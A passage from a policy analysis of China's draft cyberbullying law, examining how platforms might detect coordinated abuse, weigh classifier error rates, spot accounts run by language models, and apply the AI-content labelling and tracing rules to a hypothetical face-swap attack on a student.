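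4. A reviewer receives the whole case, with a timeline, a selection of comments and a list of accounts, and decides whether it is cyberbullying.

Finding the target is easy when someone replies to the victim or tags them. It is harder when attackers use a nickname, and harder still when the victim has no account. In the invented case of the student, the system might have to connect the face in the video with a name that appears only in the comments. The monthly count is meant to catch slow harassment, such as a nightly threat, which never causes an hourly peak but adds up to 30 flagged messages from one sender to one recipient after a month.

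The number of flagged items is not enough by itself. If a film star receives 50,000 harmless comments an hour and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, there will be 500 false flags an hour, and a rule that opens a case at 20 would never close it. The platform could also require that flagged items make up, say, a tenth of all comments about the person. But it would then miss 4,000 abusive comments about the star spread over six hours, because they would be only 1.3 per cent of the total.

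Abuse is such a small share of posts that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If one in 1,000 of a platform's 10 million daily items is abusive, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it flags 9,000 abusive items and 99,900 innocent ones. If the checks on targets and accounts then keep 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, 8,100 abusive items and 999 innocent ones remain flagged.

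| | Items | Abusive | Innocent | Share abusive | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items in a day | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 0.1% | 83,333 hours |
| Flagged by the classifier | 108,900 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% | 908 hours |
| Left after the checks on targets and accounts | 9,099 | 8,100 | 999 | 89% | 76 hours |

With eight-hour shifts, the checks reduce the number of reviewers needed from about 113 to about ten. But the platform misses 1,900 of the 10,000 abusive items, 1,000 at the classifier and 900 at the later checks. Many of those 900 would be isolated insults, which normally fall outside the draft. Others would belong to attacks that are small, slow or hard to connect to a victim.

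The result depends heavily on how well the later checks remove false flags. They may work well, because random mistakes are spread over many people while the flags from an attack concentrate on one. But mistakes also cluster, for instance when thousands of people discuss a scandal in angry but lawful terms. If the checks let through 10 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, reviewers would receive 18,090 items a day, only 45 per cent of them abusive, and would need 151 hours to review them.

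The figure of 30 seconds has some support. In a small test by Zhu and colleagues, one annotator judged about 120 comments an hour unaided, or 30 seconds each, and about 360 an hour with explanations written by a language model. At ten seconds each, the 76 hours would fall to about 25. But one person's speed on short comments is weak evidence for how long a real case takes, because the reviewer has to read a thread and find out who the target is. Someone who spends ten seconds on a comment and its explanation may also just be accepting the model's judgment.

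Running a cheap classifier first also reduces computing costs. Zhu and colleagues tested a method in which a language model answers five differently worded prompts three times each and takes a vote. It was right about 80 per cent of the time and needed at least 3.1 seconds per comment on a graphics card costing US$3,500. Checking all 10 million items this way would take about 356 such cards running around the clock, while checking only the 108,900 items the classifier had already flagged would take four.

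### How well models recognise Chinese abuse

The assumed 90 per cent is optimistic for Chinese comments judged one by one. Early filters relied on word lists and hand-written rules, according to *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026). Newer ones learn from labelled examples, but many still miss a lot of offensive comments.

Yang and colleagues tested several detection systems on their Weibo threads, which contain 38,999 comments. A language model, Doubao, labelled most of them, and people checked samples of its labels. The team measured each system's precision, the share of flagged items that were bullying, and recall, the share of all bullying that the system caught.

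| What the system judged | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single comments | Baidu's commercial text filter | 62.3% | 21.9% |
| Single comments | COLDetector, trained on an earlier Chinese dataset | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| Single comments | RoBERTa, a small language model trained on these threads | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| Whole threads | GPT-4o, given the post alone | 90.4% | 64.5% |
| Whole threads | GPT-4o, given the post and random comments | 92.0% | 78.6% |
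| Whole threads | GPT-4o, given the post and its five most-liked comments | 91.4% | 89.0% |

Baidu's filter missed nearly four in five bullying comments. RoBERTa did much better, but its precision would be far lower on a real platform, where bullying is rarer. A quarter of the comments in the dataset were bullying, so RoBERTa's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the innocent ones. If a platform handled 10 million items a day and one in 1,000 was abusive, the same error rates would produce about 800,000 flags a day, fewer than one in 100 of them correct. There would probably be fewer false flags in practice, because comments in heated Weibo threads are harder to judge than ordinary chat about food or football.

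Other research datasets contain an even higher share of the content that models are meant to detect. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) lists a Weibo sarcasm dataset of 30,327 items, about 64 per cent of which are sarcastic. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can also mislead when most comments are harmless. DeepSeek-V3 reached 81.5 per cent accuracy in the tests by Zhu and colleagues after seeing five examples. But about 81 per cent of the comments in their full dataset are harmless, so a filter that flagged nothing would score nearly as well on a sample with the same mix.

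A weak classifier can still reveal a large attack. A classifier with 90 per cent recall would flag ten of the 11 abusive comments that reach the student each minute, so a rule that opens a case at 20 flagged comments would open one after two minutes. With the recall of Baidu's filter, it would take about eight. How quickly the platform then acts would depend more on its reviewers than on its software.

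The results for whole threads also favour judging comments together. GPT-4o detected 89 per cent of the bullying threads when given the most-liked comments, but under two-thirds when given only the original post. Current models are stronger than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but they too have only the post to judge when the face-swapped video has just gone up and nobody has commented yet.

*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, also says that datasets built from threads are closer to real conditions than datasets of isolated comments, but notes that this Chinese one is still small. Just over half of its threads are cyberbullying, a higher share than in ordinary traffic, partly because the researchers searched for sensitive keywords and known incidents. The 91 per cent precision would therefore be lower on ordinary traffic.

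#### Coded wording

People who expect a filter try to get past it by swapping Chinese characters for others that sound the same, inserting emoji or breaking characters apart. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) notes that replacing words with homophones and emoji easily confuses leading language models.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detect harmful Chinese text when the shapes of its characters are altered. A writer can replace 加, for example, with its two components, 力 and 口, or with the similar-looking Japanese signs カ and ロ. The models were given 980 texts in both original and altered form. Over 176,916 paired comparisons, the share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points with the alterations. It rose by 12.5 points when both the key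 words and the text around them were altered. Two human annotators identified 99 per cent of the altered characters correctly, even without context.

Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only slightly. The share of originally correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was disguised rose by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. A feature library could do more against disguises the platform already knows, but people can invent new ones faster than a company can list them.

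The altered characters also made the models flag 4.7 percentage points more of the texts that were harmless or too unclear to judge. Many people write oddly for fun or because they use dialect, and Wang, Wang and colleagues warn platforms not to treat unusual writing as a sign of harm.

#### Sarcasm

Sarcastic abuse often contains no offensive words. One comment in Yang and colleagues' dataset says that people from Henan cannot walk past a manhole cover, alluding to a stereotype that people from the province steal them. The annotators marked 1,326 of the 9,805 bullying comments (13.5 per cent) as sarcastic.

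Context helps here too. *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (2026) describes a model that considers a comment alongside the surrounding discussion and the user's earlier posts. It outperformed models that used only the text, or the text and the discussion, at every training set size from 5,000 to 20,000 examples. The researchers generated part of their data artificially, so the advantage may be smaller on real comments. The method also intrudes on privacy, since a platform has to analyse how each person usually writes before it can judge a joke.

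#### Quoted abuse

Victims, their defenders and journalists often repeat the insults used against a victim. A filter that reacts to the insult will flag them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues classify quoted and educational uses as benign, so under their scheme a model that flags them makes an error. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs in languages other than Chinese, distinguishes hostile use from counterspeech, discussion of the word and reclamation by the group it insults. It concludes that automated moderation does not capture how differently communities view reclaimed slurs.

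If the student posts a list of the worst comments with the words "this is what I woke up to", the classifier may score that post higher than any single attack. Grouping posts by target would help a little, because it would show that the author is also the target. The law professor Wang Ran (2024), in *论网络暴力的平台技术治理*, recommends that the model take into account the relationship between the people involved, the context and the feelings of the person affected. But relationships can mislead, because two friends who insult each other every day look much like a bully and a victim until one of them complains.

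### Accounts that write with language models

According to *TeleTwin* (2026), most methods for finding coordinated accounts look for identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or posts that appear at almost the same moment. In the invented case, a script that pasted one sentence from 200 accounts would be easy to catch. But if a language model writes each comment separately, the comments can all be different, and the operator can also spread them over several hours.

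Detectors of individual bots have a similar problem. *TeleTwin* cites an earlier simulation in which detectors trained on older bots became less accurate when language models ran the accounts. Tools that estimate whether a machine wrote a text are of limited use on short social media posts in several languages. The labelling and tracing duties raise the question of whether software can establish that an item is AI-generated, but a platform cannot rely on the wording of a seven-word insult to establish this.

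Platforms can still look at how accounts behave. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) separates detection into three levels, which are the account (its profile and age), the content and the campaign. Campaign detection examines many accounts together for patterns such as tight clusters that interact mostly with one another, or bursts of activity at the same time.

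Another clue is how predictable an account is from one action to the next. Researchers measure this as entropy, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible next actions, where p is the probability of each. If an account always posts a comment straight after logging in, the entropy of that step is zero. If it is equally likely to read, like, comment or share, the entropy is two bits. Bots tend to have low entropy. An operator can add random likes and pauses, but that makes each account slower and more expensive to run.

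*TRACE-Bot* (2026) finds bots driven by language models by analysing both the meaning of what an account writes and how the account behaves. Combining the two seems the most promising approach, because an operator then has to disguise both. Wang Ran likewise proposes separate models for abusive content and for high-risk accounts. Wang also wants users to have a right to be notified of the algorithm's decision and to have it explained, which would be particularly useful to someone the software has mistaken for a bot.

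Such mistakes are likely during an attack. The 400 human attackers in the example have all seen the same video, so they arrive in the same hours as the 200 software-run accounts and write about the same student. A burst of activity is therefore good evidence of an attack but poor evidence that software is behind it. The platform can remove the abuse without evidence that software was involved, but it needs that evidence to decide whether the heavier duty on AI-enabled cyberbullying applies, or whether someone has broken the ban on manipulating many accounts.

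Published accuracy figures for bot detectors probably understate this difficulty. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* criticises the usual benchmarks for choosing their human accounts at random. Most people post far less often than bots, which makes the two too easy to tell apart. A harder test would use people who post as often as bots but do not coordinate with anyone. It would also test the detector on events newer than its training data, or on a different platform from the one it was trained on. A detector that passes only the easy test might mistake a devoted fan club for a botnet.

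### Measuring missed and wrongly flagged cases

A platform that wants to know how well its system works needs at least two error rates. The miss rate is the share of abusive items that the system fails to flag, and the false-flag rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. In the worked example, the whole pipeline has a miss rate of 19 per cent and a false-flag rate of 0.01 per cent. Even this low false-flag rate means 999 innocent items are flagged a day, or 11 per cent of everything that reaches a reviewer.

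Wrong flags are easy to count because reviewers see them. To find missed abuse, someone has to check items the system did not flag. In the example, 1,900 of the 9,990,901 items that never reach a reviewer are abusive, or about one in 5,260. A random sample of 10,000 of these items would take 83 hours to check and contain about two abusive ones. There is a 15 per cent chance that it would contain none, and the platform might then conclude that its system had missed nothing. Finding 100 misses this way would take around 4,400 hours.

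The platform can do better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged items contain 1,000 of the misses. Reviewing a sample of 10,000 from this group would find about 100 of them and take the same 83 hours. The platform must weight the results so that the group does not count for more than its share of the traffic. It also still needs a small random sample of everything else to discover kinds of abuse that the classifier scores low, such as abuse that uses a new code word.

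Article 36 requires platforms to accept and handle reports of cyberbullying risks, so they can also identify misses from justified reports of abuse the system did not flag. They cannot calculate the miss rate from reports alone, because many victims never complain and some campaigns file false reports in bulk.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues checked their annotators by secretly mixing in 1,000 comments with agreed labels, and replaced the annotations of anyone whose labels differed too much from these. A platform could check its moderators the same way. But reviewers can also disagree in good faith. The three annotators in that study had an agreement score of 0.609, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Wang and colleagues recorded only 0.333 between two annotators before the two resolved their differences. A reported miss rate of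 19 per cent could therefore change by several percentage points if a different team labelled the data.

For the purposes of Article 2, a platform should also measure whole cases, recording how many people under attack the system identified and how long it took. A system that caught 3,600 of the 4,000 comments about the student would have a miss rate of 10 per cent, but if it caught them only after the sixth hour, the student would have gone through the entire attack without help. A system that caught a quarter of the comments but opened a case within ten minutes would be far more useful.

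The draft's platform chapter sets no limit on any of these errors and does not require companies to measure them. Article 21 also does not specify what large platforms should include in their annual reports. A company could report only the number of posts it deleted, without showing how much abuse it missed or how many deletions were wrong.

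## Labelling AI-generated content and tracing its source

A platform may detect an attack on someone without knowing whether AI was involved. This matters because of the labelling and tracing duties in paragraph 3 of Article 13.

The draft leaves the methods of labelling and tracing to "relevant state regulations", above all the Labelling Measures (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, 2025), which have applied since 1 September 2025. Platforms therefore already have most of the labelling duties. The draft would give these duties a stronger legal basis, because the CAC describes the Labelling Measures as a "normative document", which ranks well below a statute. Since the draft does not repeat the rules, the departments that issued them could change what platforms must do without new legislation.

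Kenneth Zhou of the law firm JunHe, writing for Conventus Law, reads the draft as requiring labelling in order to improve traceability. In the Chinese text, only a comma separates labelling from traceability, so they could equally be separate duties. On Zhou's reading, a platform that handles labels properly has done most of what the draft requires. If the duties are separate, the platform must also be able to trace unlabelled files. The second reading fits better, because the same paragraph of the draft goes on to require tracing whenever there is a risk of AI-enabled cyberbullying, and people who make abusive videos have good reason to avoid labels.

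### What generation services must add

The CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued the Labelling Measures in March 2025. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025 (*网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*), contains the technical details. Both build on the Deep Synthesis Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), a regulation on AI-generated media.

Companies that offer AI generation to the public must put an explicit label, one that people can see or hear, on output that might mislead them. The standard's examples include face swaps and imitated voices. On a video, the label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, together with a word for "generated" or "synthesised". It must appear at the edge or in a corner of the opening picture for at least two seconds, in characters at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side (54 pixels on a 1080 by 1920 phone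 video). Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). Downloaded files must also contain the explicit label.

Article 9 of the Labelling Measures lets a user, such as a film studio, ask a service for AI-generated content without the explicit label. The service may supply it once the user agreement sets out the user's responsibilities, and must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months. The user must still declare the content as AI-generated when posting it.

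The implicit label is for computers. Generation services must write it into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a picture, recording or video, in a field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The standard prescribes these entries:

| Entry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for AI-generated, 2 for possibly AI-generated, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation service |
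| ProduceID | The service's unique number for the item |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that spreads the item |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security information, such as a digital signature |

The metadata does not include the user's name, and the ProduceID can be traced to a person only if the generation service can look up which account created the item. Each file is also allowed only one implicit label, which has room for one platform, so the metadata cannot record every platform a video has passed through.

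A digital watermark, another kind of implicit label, is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can remain when the metadata is gone. Google's SynthID, which EBU Spotlight (2026) lists among earlier systems for identifying AI content, works this way. The Labelling Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. The CAC explained that watermarks in media files and implicit labels in text were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. Making watermarks optional spares small companies an expense, but it leaves the scheme dependent on metadata, which is much easier to lose.

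### What a platform must check

Under Article 6 of the Labelling Measures, a platform sorts AI content into three grades based on the evidence and shows users a matching notice.

| Evidence | Notice to users | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly identifies the item as AI-generated | The item is AI-generated | 1 |
| The platform finds no implicit label, but the uploader declares the item AI-generated | The item may be AI-generated | 2 |
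| There is no implicit label or declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation | The item is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

An uploader's admission that content is AI-generated counts for less than metadata, which is reasonable because uploaders can be mistaken and some have reasons to lie. For example, someone could declare a genuine video of a rival to be AI-generated to discredit it.

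The platform must look for an implicit label and give users a way to declare AI content. The third grade applies when a platform detects traces of AI, but Article 6 doesn't expressly require a detector to check every upload, and it sets no minimum accuracy for one. After assigning any grade, the platform must add its name or code and an item number to the metadata.

In May 2026 the CAC also told short-video platforms to make uploaders choose one of six labels before posting, including "contains AI-generated content", "contains fictional or staged content" and "no label needed". CCTV News tested 12 large platforms and found that ten enforced the choice (*六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao did not, and still let its reporter post with one click. According to Zhang Xiaowen's commentary *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), the major platforms had fully adopted the requirements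 by 14 June and would not distribute videos that lacked a proper label. Zhang sees this as a shift from punishing fakes afterwards to blocking them in advance.

A compulsory labelling menu helps with people who forget to label their videos, but it does not stop uploaders who mean harm from mislabelling theirs. Someone posting a face-swapped video of a student can select "No label needed". That option is meant for genuine recordings of daily life, and platforms do not display it to viewers.

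### Tracing a video step by step

The draft does not define tracing (溯源) or prescribe a method. A platform could do it in five steps:

1. Find the earliest copy on its service.
2. Read the metadata of that copy and of the others.
3. Identify the account that uploaded the earliest copy.
4. Ask the generation service named in the metadata which account created the item.
5. Record what the evidence shows and how certain it is.

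For the first step, a platform can compare digital fingerprints. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes completely if the file changes at all, so it can match only identical copies. A perceptual hash is calculated from what a picture looks like, so resized or compressed copies get similar codes. Suppose each video frame has a 64-bit code and two frames count as a match if at most ten bits differ. If codes were random, two unrelated frames would match about once in 100 million comparisons, and searching for one frame among 10 million stored frames would produce a false match about one time in ten. Real pictures resemble one another far more than random codes do, so the platform should compare several frames and have a person check the result.

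Chinese platforms have some of the necessary material. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that, according to the CAC, Douyin, Weibo, Bilibili and others have expanded their databases for identifying manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. A search may also find the original footage behind a face swap, because replacing a face can leave most of the frame unchanged. Footage of the same scene with a different person's face is much better evidence of manipulation than a detector's score.

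The earliest copy on one platform may not be the earliest anywhere, since the video may have started in a private chat or on another platform. The metadata of later copies is also worth checking, because one of them may have come straight from the generation service and kept a label that the earliest upload had lost.

A platform can easily link a copy to an account, because its own upload records should show which account posted it. Identity checks are needed to establish whether the account's registered owner was the person using it.

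The generation service may be less willing to share information. The draft's platform chapter does not oblige it to answer another company's questions about its customers. Article 12 of the Labelling Measures directs services to increase their sharing of labelling information and to support the fight against crime, but it does not clearly entitle a platform to a customer's identity. The safest arrangement would be for the service to confirm to the platform that it made the item, but give the account details only to the authorities, who can demand them.

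The service may also have no record connecting a ProduceID to a user. The six-month log requirement in Article 9 covers only content supplied without an explicit label. General rules on network logs may apply to other content, but they do not necessarily require this record.

#### The student's video with its label

Suppose someone makes the video of the student with a Chinese face-swapping app and posts the file unchanged. The metadata contains the value 1, the app's name and an item number. The platform adds a notice that the video is AI-generated, identifies the account that uploaded it and asks the app's company about the item number. The company's records show which of its accounts requested the face swap and when.

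This is strong but not conclusive evidence. Someone could forge the metadata to blame another person or company. The standard's reserved entries can hold a digital signature, which lets the platform check that the label is genuine, but the signature is optional. Without one, the platform should rely on the app company's confirmation rather than the label. Even a genuine label identifies only the account that made the video. The maker may have sent it to a friend who posted it without permission.

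#### The same video without its label

If the earliest copy has no implicit label and the uploader chose "no label needed", the platform has to rely on a visible mark, a detector or the original footage. If the detector gives a high score, the platform can mark the video as suspected AI content. The platform still knows which account first posted the video on its service, but it doesn't know which generation service to ask about it.

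| Question | With an implicit label | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use AI to make the video? | Almost certainly, if the app company confirms it | Suspected; much more certain if the original footage turns up |
| Which service made it? | The app named in the metadata | Usually unknown |
| Whose account made it? | Known if the app company kept records | Unknown |
| Which account posted it first on this platform? | Known | Known |

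The uploader could claim to have found the video in a group chat. That would not excuse posting it as part of an attack, but the platform should then report that it has found the first account to post the video, not the person who made it.

Labels appear to make tracing faster. In one cross-border investigation into AI-generated fake news, the time needed to establish responsibility fell from an average of 72 hours to 12, according to a team at Xi'an Jiaotong University quoted in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026). One investigation is not enough to establish what usually happens, and 12 hours would be too slow to help the student during a six-hour attack. Tracing is mainly useful afterwards, to hold someone responsible and perhaps to stop them from doing it again.

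### How much AI content carries a label

China's published figures are not enough to answer this question. Xinhua reported that four months after the rules took effect, Doubao, DeepSeek and other big generation services had labelled more than 150 billion items, and leading social media platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. That is about one platform notice for every 680 items labelled by the generation services. The ratio does not mean platforms missed the rest, because most of what people generate, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about dinner, never appears on social media.

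Calculating the labelled share requires knowing how many AI-generated items people posted, including those nobody recognised as AI-generated. Neither the CAC nor the large platforms appear to have published an estimate.

Enforcement figures have the same weakness. In roughly two months from May 2026, platforms removed more than 241,000 short videos that broke the labelling rules, penalised over 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times, according to Science and Technology Daily's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026). These totals cover all six labels, and the CAC's published examples were of staged or invented scenes, such as actors playing impoverished delivery riders, with no mention of AI. In a separate campaign against the misuse of AI, the authorities removed over 6 million items in one phase and 5.61 million in the next, according to 香港中通社's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個*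 (2026). That campaign also targeted vulgar content and harm to children, so its totals are weak evidence about missing labels.

Users still come across unlabelled fakes. According to GMT8 Press' *Xiaohongshu* (2026), Xiaohongshu announced in February 2026 that it had received multiple complaints about AI videos impersonating public figures, some of them unlabelled, and that it would restrict recommendations of unlabelled AI content.

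Researchers have better measurements for platforms outside mainland China. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the items posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. These items should have been among the easiest to recognise, because the companies whose tools made them had promised to cooperate on labelling.

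In the audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. But Meta's own generator did not seem to add the industry's standard metadata, known as Content Credentials. Labelling can therefore work well when the generator adds a label and the platform reads it. China's rules make both steps compulsory, which is an advantage over voluntary promises.

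But labels get lost between those steps. In Indicator's test, the outcome also depended on which device was used to upload the content. Shen Yulin, deputy director of a provincial computing centre in Gansu, told Xinhua that content one Chinese platform would label could go undetected on another after a simple change of format. Xinhua's reporters also found traders selling label removal from 9.9 yuan, although Article 10 of the Labelling Measures forbids both malicious removal and supplying tools for it. There seems to be no published figure for how many Chinese labels or watermarks survive ordinary reposting, so it is unclear how often attempts to trace a reposted video would fail.

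Audits of what users see give lower results than the best figures in Indicator's test. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that 58 per cent of the AI content its researchers collected on TikTok had no label in one round and 41 per cent in the next. Only one item had a label added by TikTok, although the company had reported labelling over 4 million AI videos within a year. A platform can report millions of labels and still leave much of its AI content unlabelled, which is a reason for caution about the 220 million in China. Rankings of platforms also need caution. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of labels under EU law, explains that platforms differ in what people upload, what the algorithms recommend and which labels researchers can see.

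Even a perfect label would only partly help a victim. It would tell viewers that the student never did what the video shows, which may prevent a false rumour, but people could still enjoy the humiliation and share the video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. Its sample was not about bullying, but the finding gives no reason to expect that a label alone would slow an attack.

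### How far to trust detectors

When a video has no label or declaration, the platform needs software that can recognise synthetic media from statistical patterns that differ between generated and genuine material. A team at Renmin University's law school led by Yang Dong and Li Mingxuan argues in *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对* (2026) that the results are not yet certain enough to serve as legal evidence. Human writing can resemble a model's, and many detectors fail once a person has edited a generated text.

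Deepfake-Eval-2024, one of the better tests of video and voice detection outside the laboratory, uses fakes and genuine recordings that circulated online in 2024. Leading open-source detectors scored about 50 per cent lower on its video and 48 per cent lower on its audio than on earlier test sets, on a standard measure of how well they separate fake from real. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Both generators and detectors have improved since then, so these numbers may not describe today's tools, but the size of the drop shows that laboratory scores are a poor guide to performance on a busy platform.

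Detecting only one company's output should be easier, because the company can embed a signal in it. Since 2 August 2026, EU and Californian rules have required AI companies to offer the public a tool for detecting their own output, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for tools from 13 companies. They found six and fooled all but one. A Chinese platform could add these tools to its checks, but a negative result would not prove that a video was genuine.

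A platform also cannot resolve the difficult cases just by passing them to its moderators. The Renmin team cites an experiment in which people correctly distinguished AI-generated images from real ones about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Content that leaves no trace

The labelling scheme depends on a company to add labels and keep records. Some developers release their AI models for anyone to download, and in practice no company does this for those models. A person who runs one at home is not offering a service to the public, so the Labelling Measures' duties on generation services do not apply. The Interim Measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) likewise exclude companies and research institutions that use the technology without offering it to the public in China.

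The home user must still declare that the content is AI-generated when posting it, and would break the draft law by using it to cyberbully. But if the declaration is missing, no outside company has a record of who made the content. Tracing then ends at the uploading account, unless the police examine the uploader's computer.

Files made with foreign tools may contain Content Credentials instead of the Chinese "AIGC" field. The Labelling Measures define an implicit label broadly enough to cover such metadata, but the national standard prescribes its own format, so a platform might classify the same file as either confirmed or suspected AI-generated content. Accepting reliable metadata in any format would be sensible. Even then, a company in California has little reason to give a Chinese platform its customer's details, and US privacy law may forbid it.

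Short comments are the hardest to trace. A sentence pasted into a comment box has no file metadata, the CAC chose not to require implicit labels in text, and detectors are unreliable on so few words. The Renmin team recommends more research on labelling methods that work for short texts. Until such methods exist, a platform in the student's case can trace the 4,000 comments to 600 accounts but cannot reliably tell which comments a language model wrote unless the operator or the model's provider supplies records.

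### Real footage mistaken for AI

Labelling genuine content as AI-generated can also harm the person who posted it. In August 2026 Chinese police announced the case of a man in Yangzhou who had falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reports that the police considered such claims damaging to the companies' reputations. A bully caught on camera could likewise claim that the victim's evidence was AI-generated, and a mistaken label from the platform would seem to confirm it.

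Such mistakes could be common even with a good detector. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 videos a day with no label or declaration, and 5,000 of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 80 per cent of the AI videos and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones would flag 4,000 AI videos and 1,900 genuine ones, so almost a third of the notices would be wrong. The platform could require a higher score before adding a notice, but it would miss more fakes. The word "suspected" makes the error less serious, though many viewers will probably not distinguish between suspected and confirmed AI content.

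The Labelling Measures forbid people to harm others' lawful rights through improper labelling, but they don't set out how someone can get a wrong notice removed from their video. The right of appeal in Article 22 of the draft law may not help, because it covers restrictions on accounts, and a notice on a video is not obviously one. The Renmin team proposes a right to contest a wrong identification, first with whoever made it and then in court, with compensation if that party was at fault. Adding this right to Article 13 would be a small burden on honest platforms and would most help victims who need people to believe their recordings.

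### A duty to try, and why AI matters

The draft requires platforms to try to trace the source of AI-generated content, but not to find it. They must "implement" the labelling system, "strengthen" the ability to trace and "carry out" tracing. A platform that searched for earlier copies, read the metadata and asked the generation service should therefore have complied even if it didn't find the source. Skipping the metadata check should count as non-compliance, because the Labelling Measures expressly require it.

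Between these cases, platforms would have to guess how much effort is enough, because the draft does not specify whether they must search other services, how long they should wait for an answer or whether they need a detector for cloned voices. Jiang Yanshuang, a researcher at Beijing Normal University, told Xinhua that the technology most platforms use for regulation remains fragile, and called for clearer specifications suited to different platforms and types of content. A standard for tracing should also take account of the harm, so that platforms search longer for the source of a face swap that sets off thousands of comments than for the source of a crude joke seen by ten people.

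Removal does not depend on any of this, because Article 16 applies however the abuse was made. The use of AI matters for the notice to viewers, the duties to trace and report, and the ban in Article 31(4). A risk is enough to start tracing, so a suspected AI video plainly meant to humiliate the student should trigger that duty, while an AI-generated video of a cat should not.

Requiring platforms to trace and report the AI-related risks they discover gives them a reason not to improve their detectors. Better detection means more cases to trace and report, and a platform with a poor detector can honestly say that it discovered very few. The general duty to do more against AI-enabled abuse encourages better detection, but it is too vague to cancel this incentive.

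There is some reason to treat AI differently, because it lets a person with no editing skill make a convincing fake in minutes, and a generation service may hold records that do not exist for a video edited at home. But finding the account that started a serious attack is just as useful to the victim when no AI was involved. The legislature could require platforms to trace the origin of any serious attack and to contact a generation service only where there are signs of AI. In the student's case, the platform would then start looking for the first upload without waiting to find out whether a detector flags the video as AI-generated.

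## Limiting, removing and restoring content and accounts

The CAC's draft provides for milder measures against posts and accounts while there is only a risk of cyberbullying, and harsher ones once the platform has found cyberbullying information. Platforms would also have separate duties when victims send notices, bystanders complain or account holders appeal.

| What happens | What the platform must do | Article |
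|---|---|---|
| The platform discovers a cyberbullying risk | Stop recommending the material, re-check abnormal accounts, take steps such as warnings, traffic limits or a pause on updates, and add a risk label | 13 |
| It discovers that a user is at risk | Warn the user and explain the protective tools | 14 |
| It finds cyberbullying information | Stop transmission at once and act against the content or account | 16 |
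| That information is false or misleading | Take steps to correct it | 19 |
| An account organised or incited the abuse, or used it for marketing | Blacklist the account and prevent re-registration | 16 |
| A victim sends a notice | Promptly take the measures necessary to stop the abuse | 18 |
| Anyone complains about a risk | Deal with the complaint promptly and tell the person the result | 36 |
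| The holder of a restricted account appeals | Investigate, and lift the restriction at once if the appeal succeeds | 22 |

### Slowing the spread

When a platform stops recommending a post, people can still find it through a search or a link, but the algorithm no longer shows it to strangers. Yin Bo told An that recommendation systems can amplify cyberbullying. Suppose a video gets 100,000 views an hour, four-fifths of them from recommendations. If the platform stops recommending it after the first hour, the video gets 200,000 views over six hours instead of 600,000.

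The platform can also undo a mistaken limit by recommending the post again, although a post about that day's news may have lost its audience by then.

The meaning of "pausing updates" (暂停信息更新) is less clear. The sentence in Article 13 begins with abnormal accounts, so the phrase may mean temporarily stopping those accounts from posting. It could also mean freezing a whole discussion, which would silence the victim's defenders along with the attackers. The narrower reading is better because the measure requires only a risk of abuse.

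### Removing content and restricting accounts

Besides stopping transmission, Article 16 lists deleting, blocking, cutting links, restricting an account's functions or earnings, and closing the account, but it doesn't specify which measure suits which conduct. Wang Ran recommends applying the principle of proportionality to platforms, which would mean they choose the mildest measure that works. A platform might delete two rude comments and warn the person who wrote them, but close the account of someone who called on others to attack.

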